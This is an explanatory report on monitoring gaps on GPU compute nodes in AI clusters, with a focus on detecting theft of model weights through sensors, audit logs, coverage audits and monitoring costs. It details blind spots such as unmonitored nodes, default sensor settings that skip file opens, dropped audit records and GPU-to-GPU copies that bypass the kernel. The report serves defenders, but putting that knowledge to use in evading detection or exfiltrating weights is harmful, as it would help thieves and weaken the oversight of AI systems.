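# Logging and endpoint detection gaps on GPU compute nodes

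## GPU nodes, endpoint sensors and audit logs

A GPU node is a server with several graphics processors (GPUs), used to train an AI model or answer requests with it. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of these servers, which form a cluster together with their storage and networks. The cluster holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so they are the most valuable target for a thief.

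Organisations rely largely on endpoint detection and response (EDR) and audit logs to detect intruders. EDR is software that records activity on a machine, sends the data to a central service, raises alerts and can isolate the machine. An audit log records who did what to which object, when, from where and with what result. Both are routine on office laptops and ordinary servers, but GPU nodes often have less of either, partly because of how clusters work.

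### The parts of a cluster

Two guides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology divide a cluster into four zones. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) describes supercomputers, and *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) adapts the scheme to AI data centres.

Users enter the cluster through the access zone, where researchers submit work from a command line on the login nodes. Data transfer nodes move files in and out at high speed, often without a conventional firewall because it would slow them down. If the cluster serves a model to customers, a gateway, usually in the same zone, passes each request to a server that has the model loaded.

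The management zone belongs to the administrators. It runs the scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes that assigns jobs to nodes. It also stores the nodes' operating-system images and collects logs from the whole cluster.

The GPU nodes make up the computing zone. A fast network such as InfiniBand connects them to one another and to storage, while a slower Ethernet network carries maintenance traffic. Some nodes have no local disk and depend entirely on remote storage.

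That storage usually includes a parallel file system, which spreads data over many servers so that many nodes can read at once, and an object store, whose two basic operations, PUT and GET, write and read whole objects. Guo and colleagues point out that most of these file systems rely on the operating system of the node that mounts the files to enforce permissions. An intruder with full control of one node may therefore be able to read far more than that node's current user could.

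A training job begins when a researcher submits a script from a login node. The scheduler finds free nodes and starts the training program on each. The processes read data from shared storage, exchange results over the fast network and periodically save their state. When the job ends, the scheduler gives the nodes to another user. An inference service, which answers requests with a finished model, runs for much longer. The scheduler keeps several copies of the model (replicas) running, and each replica loads the weights into GPU memory before taking requests. In both cases a program reads the weights, and the person responsible for it may not be at a computer at the time.

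### The life of a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually in many files. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB. Checkpoints from the middle of a training run are larger because they also hold the optimiser's working state, typically a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages for each weight. At four bytes per value, these would add another 12 TB. Models in service can be much smaller. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, at 805 GB on disk, or about half a byte per parameter.

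*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Chinese technology company ByteDance saves and loads checkpoints. During training each GPU holds only a slice of the model, so the processes write their slices as separate files, plus one file that lists where everything is. They do this repeatedly because hardware failures are common and a job must be able to resume. Evaluation jobs, which test the quality of the partly trained model, then load the new checkpoint onto other machines. An evaluation may use four GPUs where training used eight, so the software has to divide the model again, which engineers call resharding. Later training stages also load the checkpoint.

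Over six months, ByteDance counted 19,844 reshardings for evaluation, 13,080 for moves between training stages and 1,870 for resuming pre-training. That is about 190 a day, excluding loads that needed no resharding. Many of these checkpoints probably belonged to small or experimental models, so the figure doesn't measure traffic on any one valuable file, but it gives an idea of the routine activity in which a defender has to spot one improper read. ByteDance's earlier practice also created more copies, because a separate job downloaded the checkpoint, resharded it and uploaded the result as new files.

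Serving nodes keep loading a model's weights after the model is finished. Zhu and colleagues explain that a service reads the weights again when it adds replicas to meet demand, replaces a failed node, or reloads a model it had unloaded to free capacity. A large read at 3 a.m. by a node that has never accessed the file before may therefore be the result of autoscaling.

Some loads of model weights barely involve storage. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a small model with 16 GB of weights started in about 11 seconds whether the files were on a network file system or local storage, because the node still had them in memory from an earlier load. After the experimenters emptied that cache, start-up took between 139 and 201 seconds, depending on the storage. The system that Zhu and colleagues built copies weights directly from the GPUs of one node to those of another, filling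 several new replicas in about a third of a second. A log on the storage servers would contain the first read of the weights and perhaps no trace of the later copies.

### What a theft leaves behind

Copying a model file leaves the original's contents, size, checksum and modification time unchanged, and the model keeps answering requests as before. Guo and colleagues describe comparing checksums as a way to monitor data integrity, but the comparison reveals only tampering, not reads. Linux file systems can store the time a file was last accessed, but that field holds only the latest access and doesn't identify who made it, and the next evaluation job may overwrite it.

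SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* reports that advanced intruders can get in, copy the weights and leave without altering the file, and the owner may never know about the theft. The article is based on an interview with two authors of a report from RAND, the research organisation that grades protection for weights from SL1 to SL5.

A theft can also come to light if the thief demands money or the model appears on a public website, but both depend on what the thief chooses to do. The transfer is harder to hide, because 2 TB takes about 27 minutes to send over a fully used 10-gigabit link. Detecting it still requires records of the traffic and a way to tell this transfer from legitimate ones. Without these, the only evidence is whatever the nodes and the storage recorded about the read.

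### How an endpoint agent works

A program normally makes a system call, a request to the operating system kernel, to read a file or open a network connection. The kernel handles these requests for every program on the machine, so it is the obvious place for a sensor.

When a process on a GPU node opens a checkpoint file, the agent's kernel hook records the program, process ID, user, file path and whether the request succeeded. A busy server makes too many system calls for the agent to keep them all, so it discards the event types that its settings exclude before anything leaves the node. It sends the rest to a central service, where analysts can search the raw events, as they can with Microsoft's Linux agent.

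The service then checks the collected events against detection rules, which are patterns that somebody has judged suspicious. One rule in Elastic's *Linux detection engineering with Auditd* matches a single process that opens five particular system files, as a well-known intrusion tool does. A comparable rule for weights might match any program other than the approved training and serving software that opens a file in the checkpoint directory. When a rule matches, the service raises an alert, and an analyst or an automatic policy can stop the process or disconnect the machine from the network. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the failure of a single node can halt a training run of several weeks, and disconnecting a GPU node may have much the same effect.

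### Where auditd and eBPF sensors get their events

auditd is the standard Linux service that writes kernel audit events to a log. An administrator supplies rules, the kernel compares system calls with them, and a match produces a record when the call finishes. In one of Elastic's examples an ordinary user tries to print a protected configuration file. The resulting event contains the path of the file, the program, the full command, the process and its parent, the terminal and the fact that the attempt failed. Without rules of this kind auditd logs very little.

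According to the manual page for *auditctl(8)*, the program that loads the rules, a rule for "read" access checks whether a program asked for permission to read when it requested to open the file. It does not examine the read calls themselves, because they would overwhelm the log. The record therefore shows that a process opened a checkpoint of the weights for reading, but not how much it read, if anything. The record can also include the identity with which the user first logged in, as well as the account that the process is running under. If a background service started the process, there may be no login to record.

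eBPF is a Linux facility for running small verified programs inside the kernel. Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, describe the sequence. A loader hands the program to the kernel, and a component called the verifier checks that the program cannot harm the kernel. The kernel translates it into machine instructions, and the loader attaches it to a hook, such as the entry to a system call. Whenever execution reaches the hook the program runs, and it can pass data to ordinary software through shared structures called maps. Nobody has to modify the kernel or restart the machine, a real advantage on nodes in the middle of a long job. Microsoft has dropped auditd as a source of supplementary events for its Linux agent and uses eBPF instead, citing less log noise and lower overhead.

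Sensors also differ in where they filter events. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering before the eBPF program runs, inside it and afterwards, and found that filtering beforehand had the lowest overhead. On recent kernels, an administrator can attach certain eBPF programs to a single container (an isolated package of software that shares the host's kernel), so that events elsewhere on the node never trigger them. auditd, which predates containers, does not record which container an event came from. If a sensor filters out an event before capturing it, investigators cannot retrieve it later.

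### Audit logs and operational logs

Clusters produce large volumes of logs, and most are operational, meaning that engineers keep them to run or debug a system. For example, Wan and colleagues built ByteCheckpoint's monitoring tools to analyse performance and find bottlenecks, which requires knowing how long a load took but not who started it.

Other logs contain part of what an audit needs. The scheduler's job log can tie a user to certain nodes at certain times, but it does not list the files that the job opened. A gateway's log of requests and responses is good evidence of how customers used the model, but it does not record who opened the weight files. An investigator can sometimes combine entries from different logs, for example by matching a job on one node with a checkpoint load in the same minute. The match is an inference, and it is weaker if clocks disagree or several jobs shared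 the node. Logs may also be open to tampering, because if a researcher's code writes the log to the researcher's own directory, an intruder who has taken over that account can edit it.

### Three meanings of "blind spot"

People use "blind spot" for three different failures, and the remedy for one does nothing for the others.

The simplest gap is a node with no sensor. Guo and colleagues observe that vendors design many security tools for stand-alone devices such as laptops, that remotely mounted storage may disable some of these tools, and that installing forensic tools on every compute node would be unreasonable. Operators can find nodes without sensors by comparing the list of nodes with the list of reporting agents, then install the missing sensors.

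A node's sensor can work properly and still not record the event in question. Trend Micro's Linux agent records process creation under its standard settings, but records file opens only in what the company calls "hypersensitive mode". According to Falco's *Advanced Performance Tuning*, the open-source sensor by default traces only the system calls that its rules and internal bookkeeping require. A dashboard can therefore show a healthy agent on every node even though no checkpoint reads are being recorded. Changing the settings will often fix this, with some loss of performance. It will not help when data moves directly between the memories of two nodes, because such transfers may bypass the kernel, as Guo and colleagues note. A better place to record GPU-to-GPU copies is the serving software that initiates them.

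Finally, a record can be lost even after a sensor captures the event. auditd's records wait in a queue of limited length. When the queue overflows, the kernel ignores the loss, prints a warning or halts the machine, depending on a setting. *auditctl(8)* suggests that secure environments will probably want the halt, but that is hard to justify on a node in the middle of a training run. Falco's documentation also describes dropped events and advises users to enlarge the buffer or trace fewer calls.

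Houssel and colleagues ran bursts of 50,000 operations against five research systems that collect kernel events. The four that turn events into graphs lost between 90 and 100 per cent of them in most tests, while the fifth, which writes a plain stream of events, lost none. The tests used default settings and artificial load, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a commercial agent would perform on a GPU node, but they are reason enough to check auditd's count of lost records. Even a record that gets through the queue is lost if it stays on a node that has no disk and restarts after each job.

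## Finding out which nodes are monitored

An agent's dashboard lists only the machines that have the agent, so a coverage audit starts from a list of all the nodes and checks whether an event on each one would reach the central log.

### The steps of a coverage audit

The auditor first needs a complete list of nodes, which no single system can supply. The scheduler lists the nodes it can assign to jobs, but it may omit a server an engineer has withdrawn for debugging. A company that trains with Slurm and serves models with Kubernetes has two schedulers to check. The hardware inventory, or the cloud provider's list of rented machines, should fill in the omissions. A third list comes from network records, which show the addresses the cluster has assigned and the machines attached to its switches. A machine that appears on one list but not another needs an explanation, because it may be a node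 that nobody maintains.

In *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, a draft NIST guide, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) warn that scanning a cluster with an ordinary office security tool can slow it down and return incorrect results. They suggest checking the hardware while nodes are idle, or through a separate channel ("out of band"). Many servers have a management controller that works even when the operating system doesn't, and administrators use it to switch unresponsive machines on and off (Guo and colleagues, NIST, 2024). An inventory taken through these controllers can include nodes that do not respond to a scan.

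The next step is to match the list to the agents enrolled with the central service. Serial numbers are a better key than host names, which administrators may reuse when they replace a broken server. If a diskless node enrols again at every restart, it leaves old registrations behind, and the console may then count more agents than there are nodes. Argonne's *March mini-update* describes this kind of matching at a US national laboratory that was installing CrowdStrike, a commercial EDR product. Most of the hosts without the agent were machines that their users managed themselves. On a GPU cluster, the most likely counterparts are nodes that run a research team's own image.

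Enrolment shows only that an agent once registered, so the auditor then searches the central log for recent events from each node other than the agent's regular "still here" messages. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* summarises the logging reference that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released in August 2026. CISA warns that a connected log source can still be useless in an incident if its data arrives late, lacks key details or has unreliable timestamps. The auditor should therefore compare the time of an event on the node with the time it reached the log. Delays matter most on diskless nodes, which lose any unsent records when they restart.

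The next check is whether the agent runs with full function, since some agents fall back to a reduced mode when they do not support a node's kernel. On a node that can read model weights, the agent should also be set to record file opens. Guo, Licata and colleagues accept scanning one node from an identical group, or one copy of a diskless image, for vulnerabilities. That is reasonable for finding outdated software, but the agent needs checking on the nodes themselves, because an agent included in the image can still fail to start on some of them.

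The last step is a harmless test. The auditor puts a dummy file with a unique name in the checkpoint directory, submits an ordinary job that opens it, and searches the central log for the file name. The record should show the correct node, user, program and time. If the organisation runs its jobs in containers, the test job should run in one too. Some tests should run while the node is busy, when the sensor is most likely to drop events. One successful test shows that the node has a sensor, that its settings include file opens, and that the event reached the central log.

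The test takes almost no computing time, so an operator can run it on every node. Guo and colleagues recommend a health check at the end of each job, and the test could be part of it. A random sample is enough for a first audit. If 100 sampled nodes all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the nodes would fail. The sample has to be random because the nodes that engineers volunteer are probably the ones they maintain best.

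### An invented example

Suppose a company has 4,000 GPU nodes. The figures are invented, and each row of the table counts only nodes that passed the check in the row above.

| Check | Nodes that pass | Share of all nodes | Lost at this check |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the combined list | 4,000 | 100% | – |
| Agent enrolled | 3,300 | 82.5% | 700 |
| Events received in the last day | 2,900 | 72.5% | 400 |
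| Agent runs with full function | 2,500 | 62.5% | 400 |

The security team might report coverage of 82.5%, but the correct figure is 62.5%, because 800 of the nodes with an agent would not provide all the data an investigator needs. Of these, 400 have stopped reporting, and somebody needs to find out why. The other 400 have agents running with reduced function, and probably need a different kernel, agent version or configuration. The 700 nodes without an agent need one installed.

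Some of the silent nodes may have been switched off. If the scheduler and the management controllers both show that 100 of them were off all day, the auditor can exclude them from the total, which raises coverage to 2,500 of 3,900, or 64%. The test event may lower the figure. If ten of 100 sampled nodes that appear fully functional fail the test, the best estimate drops to about 2,250 working nodes, or 56% of the original 4,000.

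The US government now uses a comparable measure for its own systems. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, grades agencies on the share of inventoried assets whose required logs are searchable and retrievable. Level 1 begins at 50%, Level 2 at 80%, Level 3 at 90% and Level 4 at 95%. By analogy, the invented company would think it was at Level 2 when it was at Level 1. Agencies must reach Level 3 within 320 days of the release of CISA's reference. The memorandum doesn't bind private companies, but they can compare their own coverage with its thresholds.

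Vought grades the inventory separately, and the lowest grade on any element decides the overall level. The separate grade matters because a percentage of inventoried assets leaves out any assets missing from the inventory. At Level 3, an agency's inventory may contain only 90% of its assets, and its logs may cover only 90% of those, so real coverage may be only 81%. An AI company that counts nodes from the scheduler alone could overstate its coverage in the same way without noticing.

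### Counting the nodes that can read weights

An overall percentage counts every node equally, but most nodes are of no use to a thief who wants the model weights. Suppose that 600 of the 4,000 nodes in the invented example can read the company's most valuable model, and that only 240 of these have a fully working sensor. Coverage is then 40% on those 600 nodes and 66% on the other 3,400. The company could repair the sensors on 300 of the less important nodes and raise overall coverage from 62.5% to 70% without making theft of the weights any easier to detect.

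This could easily happen. The nodes that handle the newest model may run the newest hardware and the most customised software, and their owners may be the least willing to accept an interruption. An administrator under pressure to improve a percentage would naturally start with the easy nodes.

Whether a node belongs in the group depends on the access it has, and its current job is a poor guide to that. Every node that mounts a parallel file system with the weights should count, even if its present user has no right to open them, because an intruder who controls the node may be able to. For an object store, the group should include every node that holds or can obtain a credential for the weights. Nodes that receive weights directly from another node's GPUs also belong, as do some machines without GPUs, since login and data transfer nodes often give users access to the same storage.

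Many more nodes may be able to reach the weights than the company expected. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on the configuration, an intruder with root (full administrator rights) on one compute node may in effect have root on every system in the cluster. In a cluster configured that way, all 4,000 nodes are possible routes to the weights. The company can either monitor them all or reduce the number that can reach the files, and the second option may be cheaper.

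### NIST's advice on compute nodes

Many operators of large clusters leave compute nodes lightly monitored on purpose, and they can find support for this in NIST's guidance. The *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, which NIST released in final form on 4 May 2026, starts from the "moderate" baseline in NIST's general catalogue of security controls and adapts 60 controls to supercomputers and AI training clusters.

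In the public draft of May 2025, Guo, Licata and colleagues advise operators to log the management zone in most detail, then the access zone, and to give storage and compute nodes the lowest priority. Operators may also record fewer kinds of event to protect performance, if they can tolerate the risk, and may adapt malware protection zone by zone if it slows the system or endangers its mission. NIST invited public comments on the draft, so operators who want to rely on these provisions should check them against the final text.

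Part of the reasoning is that a parallel job can produce the same event on many nodes at once, and the duplicates can slow the system without telling an analyst anything new. However, the draft does not justify switching logging off. Guo, Licata and colleagues recommend central logging, and they caution that cutting back records of administrator actions may be riskier than discarding other events. They consider real-time scanning of processes the most effective approach to malware, and this scanning requires some kind of sensor on the node.

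This ranking suits an owner of model weights poorly, because storage and compute nodes are the two places where a read of the weights would leave a direct record. A supercomputing centre that mostly worries about intruders taking over the machine can reasonably put both last, but a company whose main worry is file copying has different priorities. The draft allows for this, since it encourages operators to adapt the overlay to their own needs.

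The ranking has also lost some of its authority. Guo, Licata and colleagues took it from CISA's guide to a 2021 White House memorandum on logging. Vought rescinded that memorandum on 22 May 2026, less than three weeks after NIST released the final overlay. Under the new memorandum, agencies must collect logs that let them identify access to data and determine how much data an incident affected. This requirement covers federal information systems, except national security systems and certain defence and intelligence systems. An agency with few logs from its cluster's compute nodes would have to identify access and measure the amount of data affected using other evidence, such as storage logs.

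### What laboratories and universities do

Several institutions make this distinction in their own rules. Argonne (2023) announced that it would install CrowdStrike on all the Linux machines it managed, including desktops, servers and login nodes, but not on its supercomputers' compute nodes. The announcement linked to the federal memorandum on EDR, so the laboratory made this exception during a programme to extend monitoring.

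Purdue University's *High Performance Computing (HPC) Security* (2026) tells administrators to follow both of NIST's guides. It requires them to collect and review logs from login nodes, schedulers and management interfaces, but does not list compute nodes. An administrator could reasonably conclude that logging on compute nodes is optional, although a separate duty to preserve evidence might require some of it.

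Other rules depend on the data. The University of California's *Event Logging Standard* excludes research computing unless the work involves information at Protection Level 3 or higher, or another of its criteria applies. This approach would suit model weights well if somebody classified them. A new checkpoint from an experimental run may not be classified until the model proves valuable, and by then many nodes will have read it.

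An exemption can also come with obligations. UC San Diego's *SPS Policy on Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR) and Vulnerability Assessment Scanning*, which applies to one of the university's schools, requires a system without EDR to have substitutes such as network separation, logging and restricted access. Staff must monitor the system manually for threats, and the exemption comes up for review every year. An AI company could use similar terms for GPU nodes that cannot run an agent. Manual monitoring would be the hardest term to meet on thousands of machines, so automated records from the storage servers or the network would have to replace most of it.

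Not every institution makes such an exception. The University of Maryland's *Important Cybersecurity Reminder and Task* requires CrowdStrike on all computers that the university owns or operates. The notice doesn't mention compute nodes, so it is weak evidence that the agent runs on them.

Performance only partly explains these choices. Dark Reading's *Security Is a Second-Class Citizen in High-Performance Computing* (2022) reports on a panel at that year's main supercomputing conference, where some administrators complained that their contracts with system vendors put speed first and that installing their own security tools would have been a breach. A US defence official on the panel said that any money spent on security comes out of what could be spent on performance. An auditor who finds a large group of nodes without agents should therefore ask who has the right to change their software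 before blaming the security team.

### The perimeter argument

The case for light monitoring inside a cluster is based on the cluster's layout. Outsiders can reach only the access zone, where users should have to pass multi-factor authentication. The compute nodes sit behind it on private networks, and under the draft overlay users may enter only the nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. An operator who watches the few entrances closely should therefore catch intruders before they reach the many machines inside. A summary hosted by SANS, a security training organisation, calls this a standard solution and describes the interior as "an enclave of lightly monitored compute nodes". A US defence official called this interior the soft underbelly of a supercomputer.

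Monitoring only the login nodes saves computing capacity. According to *Securing the Soft Underbelly of a Supercomputer with BPF Probes* (2021), security measures must not reduce a cluster's performance by more than a fixed share, possibly as little as 1%. On a 4,000-node cluster, 1% is the output of 40 nodes. Login nodes are also easier to monitor, because they work much like ordinary servers and general security tools suit them, whereas compute nodes run whatever code researchers have recently written. Guo, Licata and colleagues think it may be impractical to keep a list of approved programs on such a system. Without one, alerting on every unfamiliar program would produce mostly false alarms.

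The argument is useful for deciding where to put the first sensors. An intruder in the management zone could alter the image of every node, so that zone deserves the most detailed logs. But the argument is a much weaker reason to leave the interior unlogged, because it depends on an attack looking different from normal use at the entrance.

Stolen credentials undermine that assumption. A second factor stops a thief who has only a password, but Guo and colleagues also list session hijacking, in which the intruder takes over a connection after the user has logged in. The intruder may then meet few further checks. Guo, Licata and colleagues allow connections between nodes without a second factor as long as the identity stays the same, and they note that operators often set no limit on how long a user can stay logged in. Good monitoring of the login node may still catch a login from an unusual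 location or at an unusual hour. If it doesn't, the login node's records will look like those of an ordinary user submitting an ordinary job, and only records from the compute node or the storage can show what the job read.

An insider doesn't need to break in, because researchers and administrators have legitimate accounts. The threats Guo and colleagues list include an insider who deliberately uploads malicious code. Sensors on compute nodes are of limited help here, because someone on the model's own team may be allowed to open the weights, and the access would be logged as a permitted read. An investigator could still use the log to find out who opened which files and when, and compare that with the person's assigned work. For administrators, the main need is to know who used the root account. According to Dark Reading, engineers at MIT have no direct root access and instead use a command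 that grants them root powers and records who did what.

Malicious code inside an authorised job is the hardest case for perimeter defences. A researcher might install a tampered software package and submit a training job as usual. The person, the login and the job are all genuine, and the harmful program starts only on the compute node, with the researcher's permissions. Guo, Licata and colleagues rely partly on malware protection on users' own computers to scan data before it reaches the cluster. This scanning misses packages that researchers download directly to a login node. Containers make detection harder because some auditing tools cannot inspect their contents.

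Monitoring the perimeter gives the operator a second chance to detect a theft, because stolen weights still have to leave the cluster. Guo, Licata and colleagues want users' connections between the cluster and the outside to pass through the access zone, where an operator can watch for large transfers. They also note that legitimate flows there are often large and fast enough to overwhelm standard monitoring tools, and suggest inspecting a copy of the traffic as one remedy, so that the original is not delayed. Perimeter monitoring may be the best control available on a cluster whose nodes cannot run agents, but it cannot establish which files a program opened, and encryption may hide what a transfer contained.

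In NIST's 2024 guide, Guo and colleagues advise against applying the same security measures everywhere and suggest dividing nodes into types with different controls. A company could keep most of the saving by treating the nodes that can read weights as one type, with full sensors, and monitoring the rest lightly. In the invented cluster, a sensor that reduces performance by 1% would then use up the output of six nodes instead of 40. This works only if a real barrier between the two groups prevents someone with root on a lightly monitored node from reaching the weights.

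### How common the gap is

These policies and guides show that light monitoring of compute nodes is an accepted practice at US public institutions, but none gives the number of nodes that have a working sensor. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security Practices in HPC & HPC Cloud* (2020) surveys the field but predates today's large AI clusters. *60 Security Professionals Walk Into A Room* (Lee, 2025) describes a meeting of people from about 15 organisations involved in securing government supercomputers. Each organisation could run the audit above on its own systems, so more recent figures should be obtainable.

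Very little of the public evidence concerns the companies that train the most capable models. None of the guides and policies discussed here gives the share of a frontier laboratory's GPU nodes that would record a read of the model weights, and supercomputing practice cannot be used to estimate it reliably. These companies have a stronger commercial reason than universities to protect their files, and they do not have to open their clusters to hundreds of outside research groups. But they face the same pressure to keep expensive hardware busy, and their researchers also want to run their own software.

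An auditor, insurer, or other outsider judging such a company should ask for the count at every step of the audit, with the nodes that can read weights listed separately, and for the date and results of the last test event. A statement that the company "has EDR deployed across its fleet" could describe the invented cluster at 82.5%, at 62.5%, or at 40% on the nodes that hold the weights.

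## Measuring what monitoring costs a GPU workload

Operators who monitor compute nodes lightly usually do so to preserve performance. How much they preserve depends on what the sensor would record and what the node is running. A sensor that logs every read and write can make a file-heavy program several times slower, while one that logs only file opens in the checkpoint directory may have no measurable effect. Published figures include both extremes, so a company needs to work out where its own sensors and jobs fall between them.

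### Event rate and cost per event

A sensor's processing load on a node is roughly the number of events per second multiplied by the CPU time each event takes. Forwarding and storing the records use additional resources.

The time per event varies widely with the sensor's design. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) describes an eBPF sensor and reports timings for its parts on a 12-core desktop processor. Queueing a record for the logging program took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking that program took about 2.9. A sensor that did both for every system call would spend 3.7 microseconds per call. The eAudit sensor instead queues records in batches of 100 and wakes the logging program once every eight batches. Across the paper's benchmarks, it took a median of 48 nanoseconds per call.

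In *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, Galletta (2026) timed a monitor for file opens on a laptop. Opening and closing a file took 1,318 nanoseconds without the monitor, and a simple policy added 240. About 70% of the extra time was spent working out the file's path. For a process outside the policy's scope, the monitor added only 61 nanoseconds, because it checked the process first and then stopped. Limiting a rule to certain processes therefore saves time, but a sensor that guards weight files has to watch every process that could open them.

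The table converts these times into a share of one CPU core.

| Sensor | 1,000 events a second | 100,000 events a second | 1 million events a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBPF with batching (48 ns) | 0.005% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| eBPF with path lookup (240 ns) | 0.02% | 2.4% | 24% |
| eBPF without batching (3.7 µs) | 0.4% | 37% | 370% |

A GPU node may have more than 100 CPU cores, so 37% of one core is a small share of the machine. But the part of the sensor that runs inside the kernel delays the process that made the call, and that process may be the one feeding a GPU.

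An early test of auditd gave a much worse result. In *Linux audit performance impact*, Viswanath (2015) reported that a machine at HP went from 200,000 open and close calls a second to 3,000 with auditing on, or about 330 extra microseconds per call. The machine had a single CPU and old software, and the test program only opened and closed files, so a training job would slow down far less. Still, Grubb (2019) of Red Hat advised auditing selectively, writing in *overhead of auditd* that auditing every system call of every program "will kill your system".

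### When a GPU job makes system calls

During the main computation, a training program makes few system calls, so a sensor that hooks them rarely runs. The CPU places instructions for the GPU in shared memory, the GPU executes them, and results often travel to other nodes without passing through the kernel.

Compiling software on ordinary processors is a rough analogue of a GPU workload, because it uses a lot of CPU time but makes relatively few system calls. Sekar and colleagues found that sysdig, a widely used open-source tracing tool, recorded nearly all events while they compiled the Linux kernel. On programs that used files and system calls more heavily, sysdig lost most events when many cores were busy, and more than 95% in the worst case.

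Data loading creates more work for the sensor. If the training data consists of millions of small files, the job has to open each one, read it at least once and close it. Many teams pack their data into large files to speed up loading, which also cuts the number of events.

Checkpoints produce bursts of events, and the size of each burst depends on whether the sensor records file opens or reads. Suppose a 2 TB checkpoint consists of 1,000 files and the software reads one megabyte at a time. Loading it once takes 1,000 opens and 2 million reads. Recording reads as well as opens would show how much data the program read, but would produce about 2,000 times as many events.

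Start-up produces another burst, because a Python program opens thousands of library files before it does any useful work. Suppose 1,000 nodes each start eight processes, and each process opens 5,000 files. At 240 nanoseconds per open, each node spends only about 10 milliseconds on monitoring. But the whole job produces 40 million events. Sekar and colleagues found that auditd's records average 850 bytes, so the central log would receive 34 GB within a minute or two. This may overload the log service before it slows the nodes noticeably.

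### Forwarding and storage

Logging everything quickly becomes impractical. In a three-minute run of a benchmark that imitates a mail server, sysdig wrote 9 GB of logs and auditd wrote 26 GB. Assuming that an average host would be a tenth as busy, Sekar and colleagues estimated from sysdig's figure that each host would produce more than 400 GB of logs per day. The same arithmetic gives about 1.2 TB for auditd. At the daily estimate for sysdig, a company with 4,000 nodes would collect about 1.7 petabytes a day. All of these daily figures are extrapolated from one artificial workload.

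Selective rules reduce this volume to a manageable amount. A node that opens 100 files a second and records only the opens would produce about 7 GB a day in auditd's format, or 29 TB a day across 4,000 nodes. A rule limited to the checkpoint directory would produce a small fraction of that. A more compact format also reduces the volume. Records in Sekar and colleagues' system averaged 17 bytes for the same information that took auditd 850.

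Removing duplicates before forwarding also helps. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, built a version of their logging system that drops repeated events inside the kernel. It removed 88% of the records in stress tests and about half in tests with ordinary applications. The filter drops a call if the same process repeats it with the same arguments within a second. An investigator would still see that a process had opened a weight file, but not how many times it did so in that second.

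The records also need to leave the node without disturbing the job. *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (2025) includes an experiment in which a burst of traffic at a node's network card coincided with slower communication between GPUs. The agent should therefore send logs at a steady rate, over the maintenance network if there is one.

### Small delays across many nodes

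In synchronous training, each GPU works on its own share of the data, then all of them exchange results. None can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so a brief delay on one node holds up the whole job.

Suppose a job uses 1,000 nodes, and each node has a 0.1% chance per step of a 50-millisecond delay because its agent is busy. The chance that no node is late is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so at least one node is late in about 63% of steps. The average step becomes about 32 milliseconds longer. If a step normally takes five seconds, the job slows down by about 0.6%.

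On a single node, the same delays would add an average of 0.05 milliseconds per step, or 0.001%. A test on one machine would almost certainly not detect these delays, even though they reduce the full job's output by the equivalent of six nodes.

The calculation assumes that the delays are independent. If all the agents did their housekeeping at the same moment, the whole job would be late in only 0.1% of steps, and the average loss would fall back to 0.001%. The calculation also assumes that the nodes wait for one another once per step, whereas real jobs exchange data many times per step. Delays at different points in a step can then add up, to a maximum of about 1% in this example. However, the CPU usually queues work for the GPU in advance, so a short delay may have no effect.

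Supercomputer researchers call these interruptions operating-system noise. In 2003 Fabrizio Petrini, Darren Kerbyson and Scott Pakin of Los Alamos National Laboratory investigated why ASCI Q, then the world's second-fastest supercomputer, ran an important program much more slowly than their model predicted. They traced the problem to small background tasks on the nodes, and removing or rearranging these made the program up to twice as fast. In 2010 Torsten Hoefler, Timo Schneider and Andrew Lumsdaine simulated noise on larger systems and found that the scale at which it becomes a bottleneck depends on the system and on the pattern of the interruptions. An agent's average CPU use is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a large job. An agent that runs briefly and often may slow the job less than one that uses the same total CPU time in rare, long bursts.

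Operators can reserve a few CPU cores for the agent and keep the training processes off them. This protects the job from the agent's background work, though not from the small delay that a kernel hook adds to each call.

### Latency in inference

An inference service usually runs each copy of the model on one node or a few, so a delay affects only the requests that copy is handling. Throughput hardly changes, but some users wait longer. Operators therefore track the slowest requests, often using 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish.

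Suppose a service always takes 200 milliseconds to produce the first word of a reply, and a monitoring agent pauses the server for 50 milliseconds every ten seconds. The average wait rises by only about one millisecond, but around 2% of requests now take 250 milliseconds, so the 99th-percentile wait rises by a quarter. A company that tested only average speed would approve the agent and then receive complaints about the slower requests.

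The overhead per system call is less of a concern when a GPU node is serving a language model. Galletta loaded a security policy on a machine running the web server nginx, and throughput fell by 5.5%, from about 156,000 requests a second to 147,000. Each request fetched a one-kilobyte file, so system calls made up much of the server's work. A language model spends far more time computing each reply, so the same monitor would probably have little effect on its throughput.

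### Four studies on ordinary processors

The most encouraging test was done on a real cluster. Billy Wilson, who runs a university cluster, describes the test in *Securing the Soft Underbelly of a Supercomputer with BPF Probes*. Wilson ran Linpack, the standard supercomputer benchmark, on eight CPU nodes joined by InfiniBand, with and without four eBPF scripts that recorded domain-name lookups, changes of user, SSH tunnels and outgoing network connections. During the monitored runs, another script ran a harmless simulated attack every 1 to 15 seconds.

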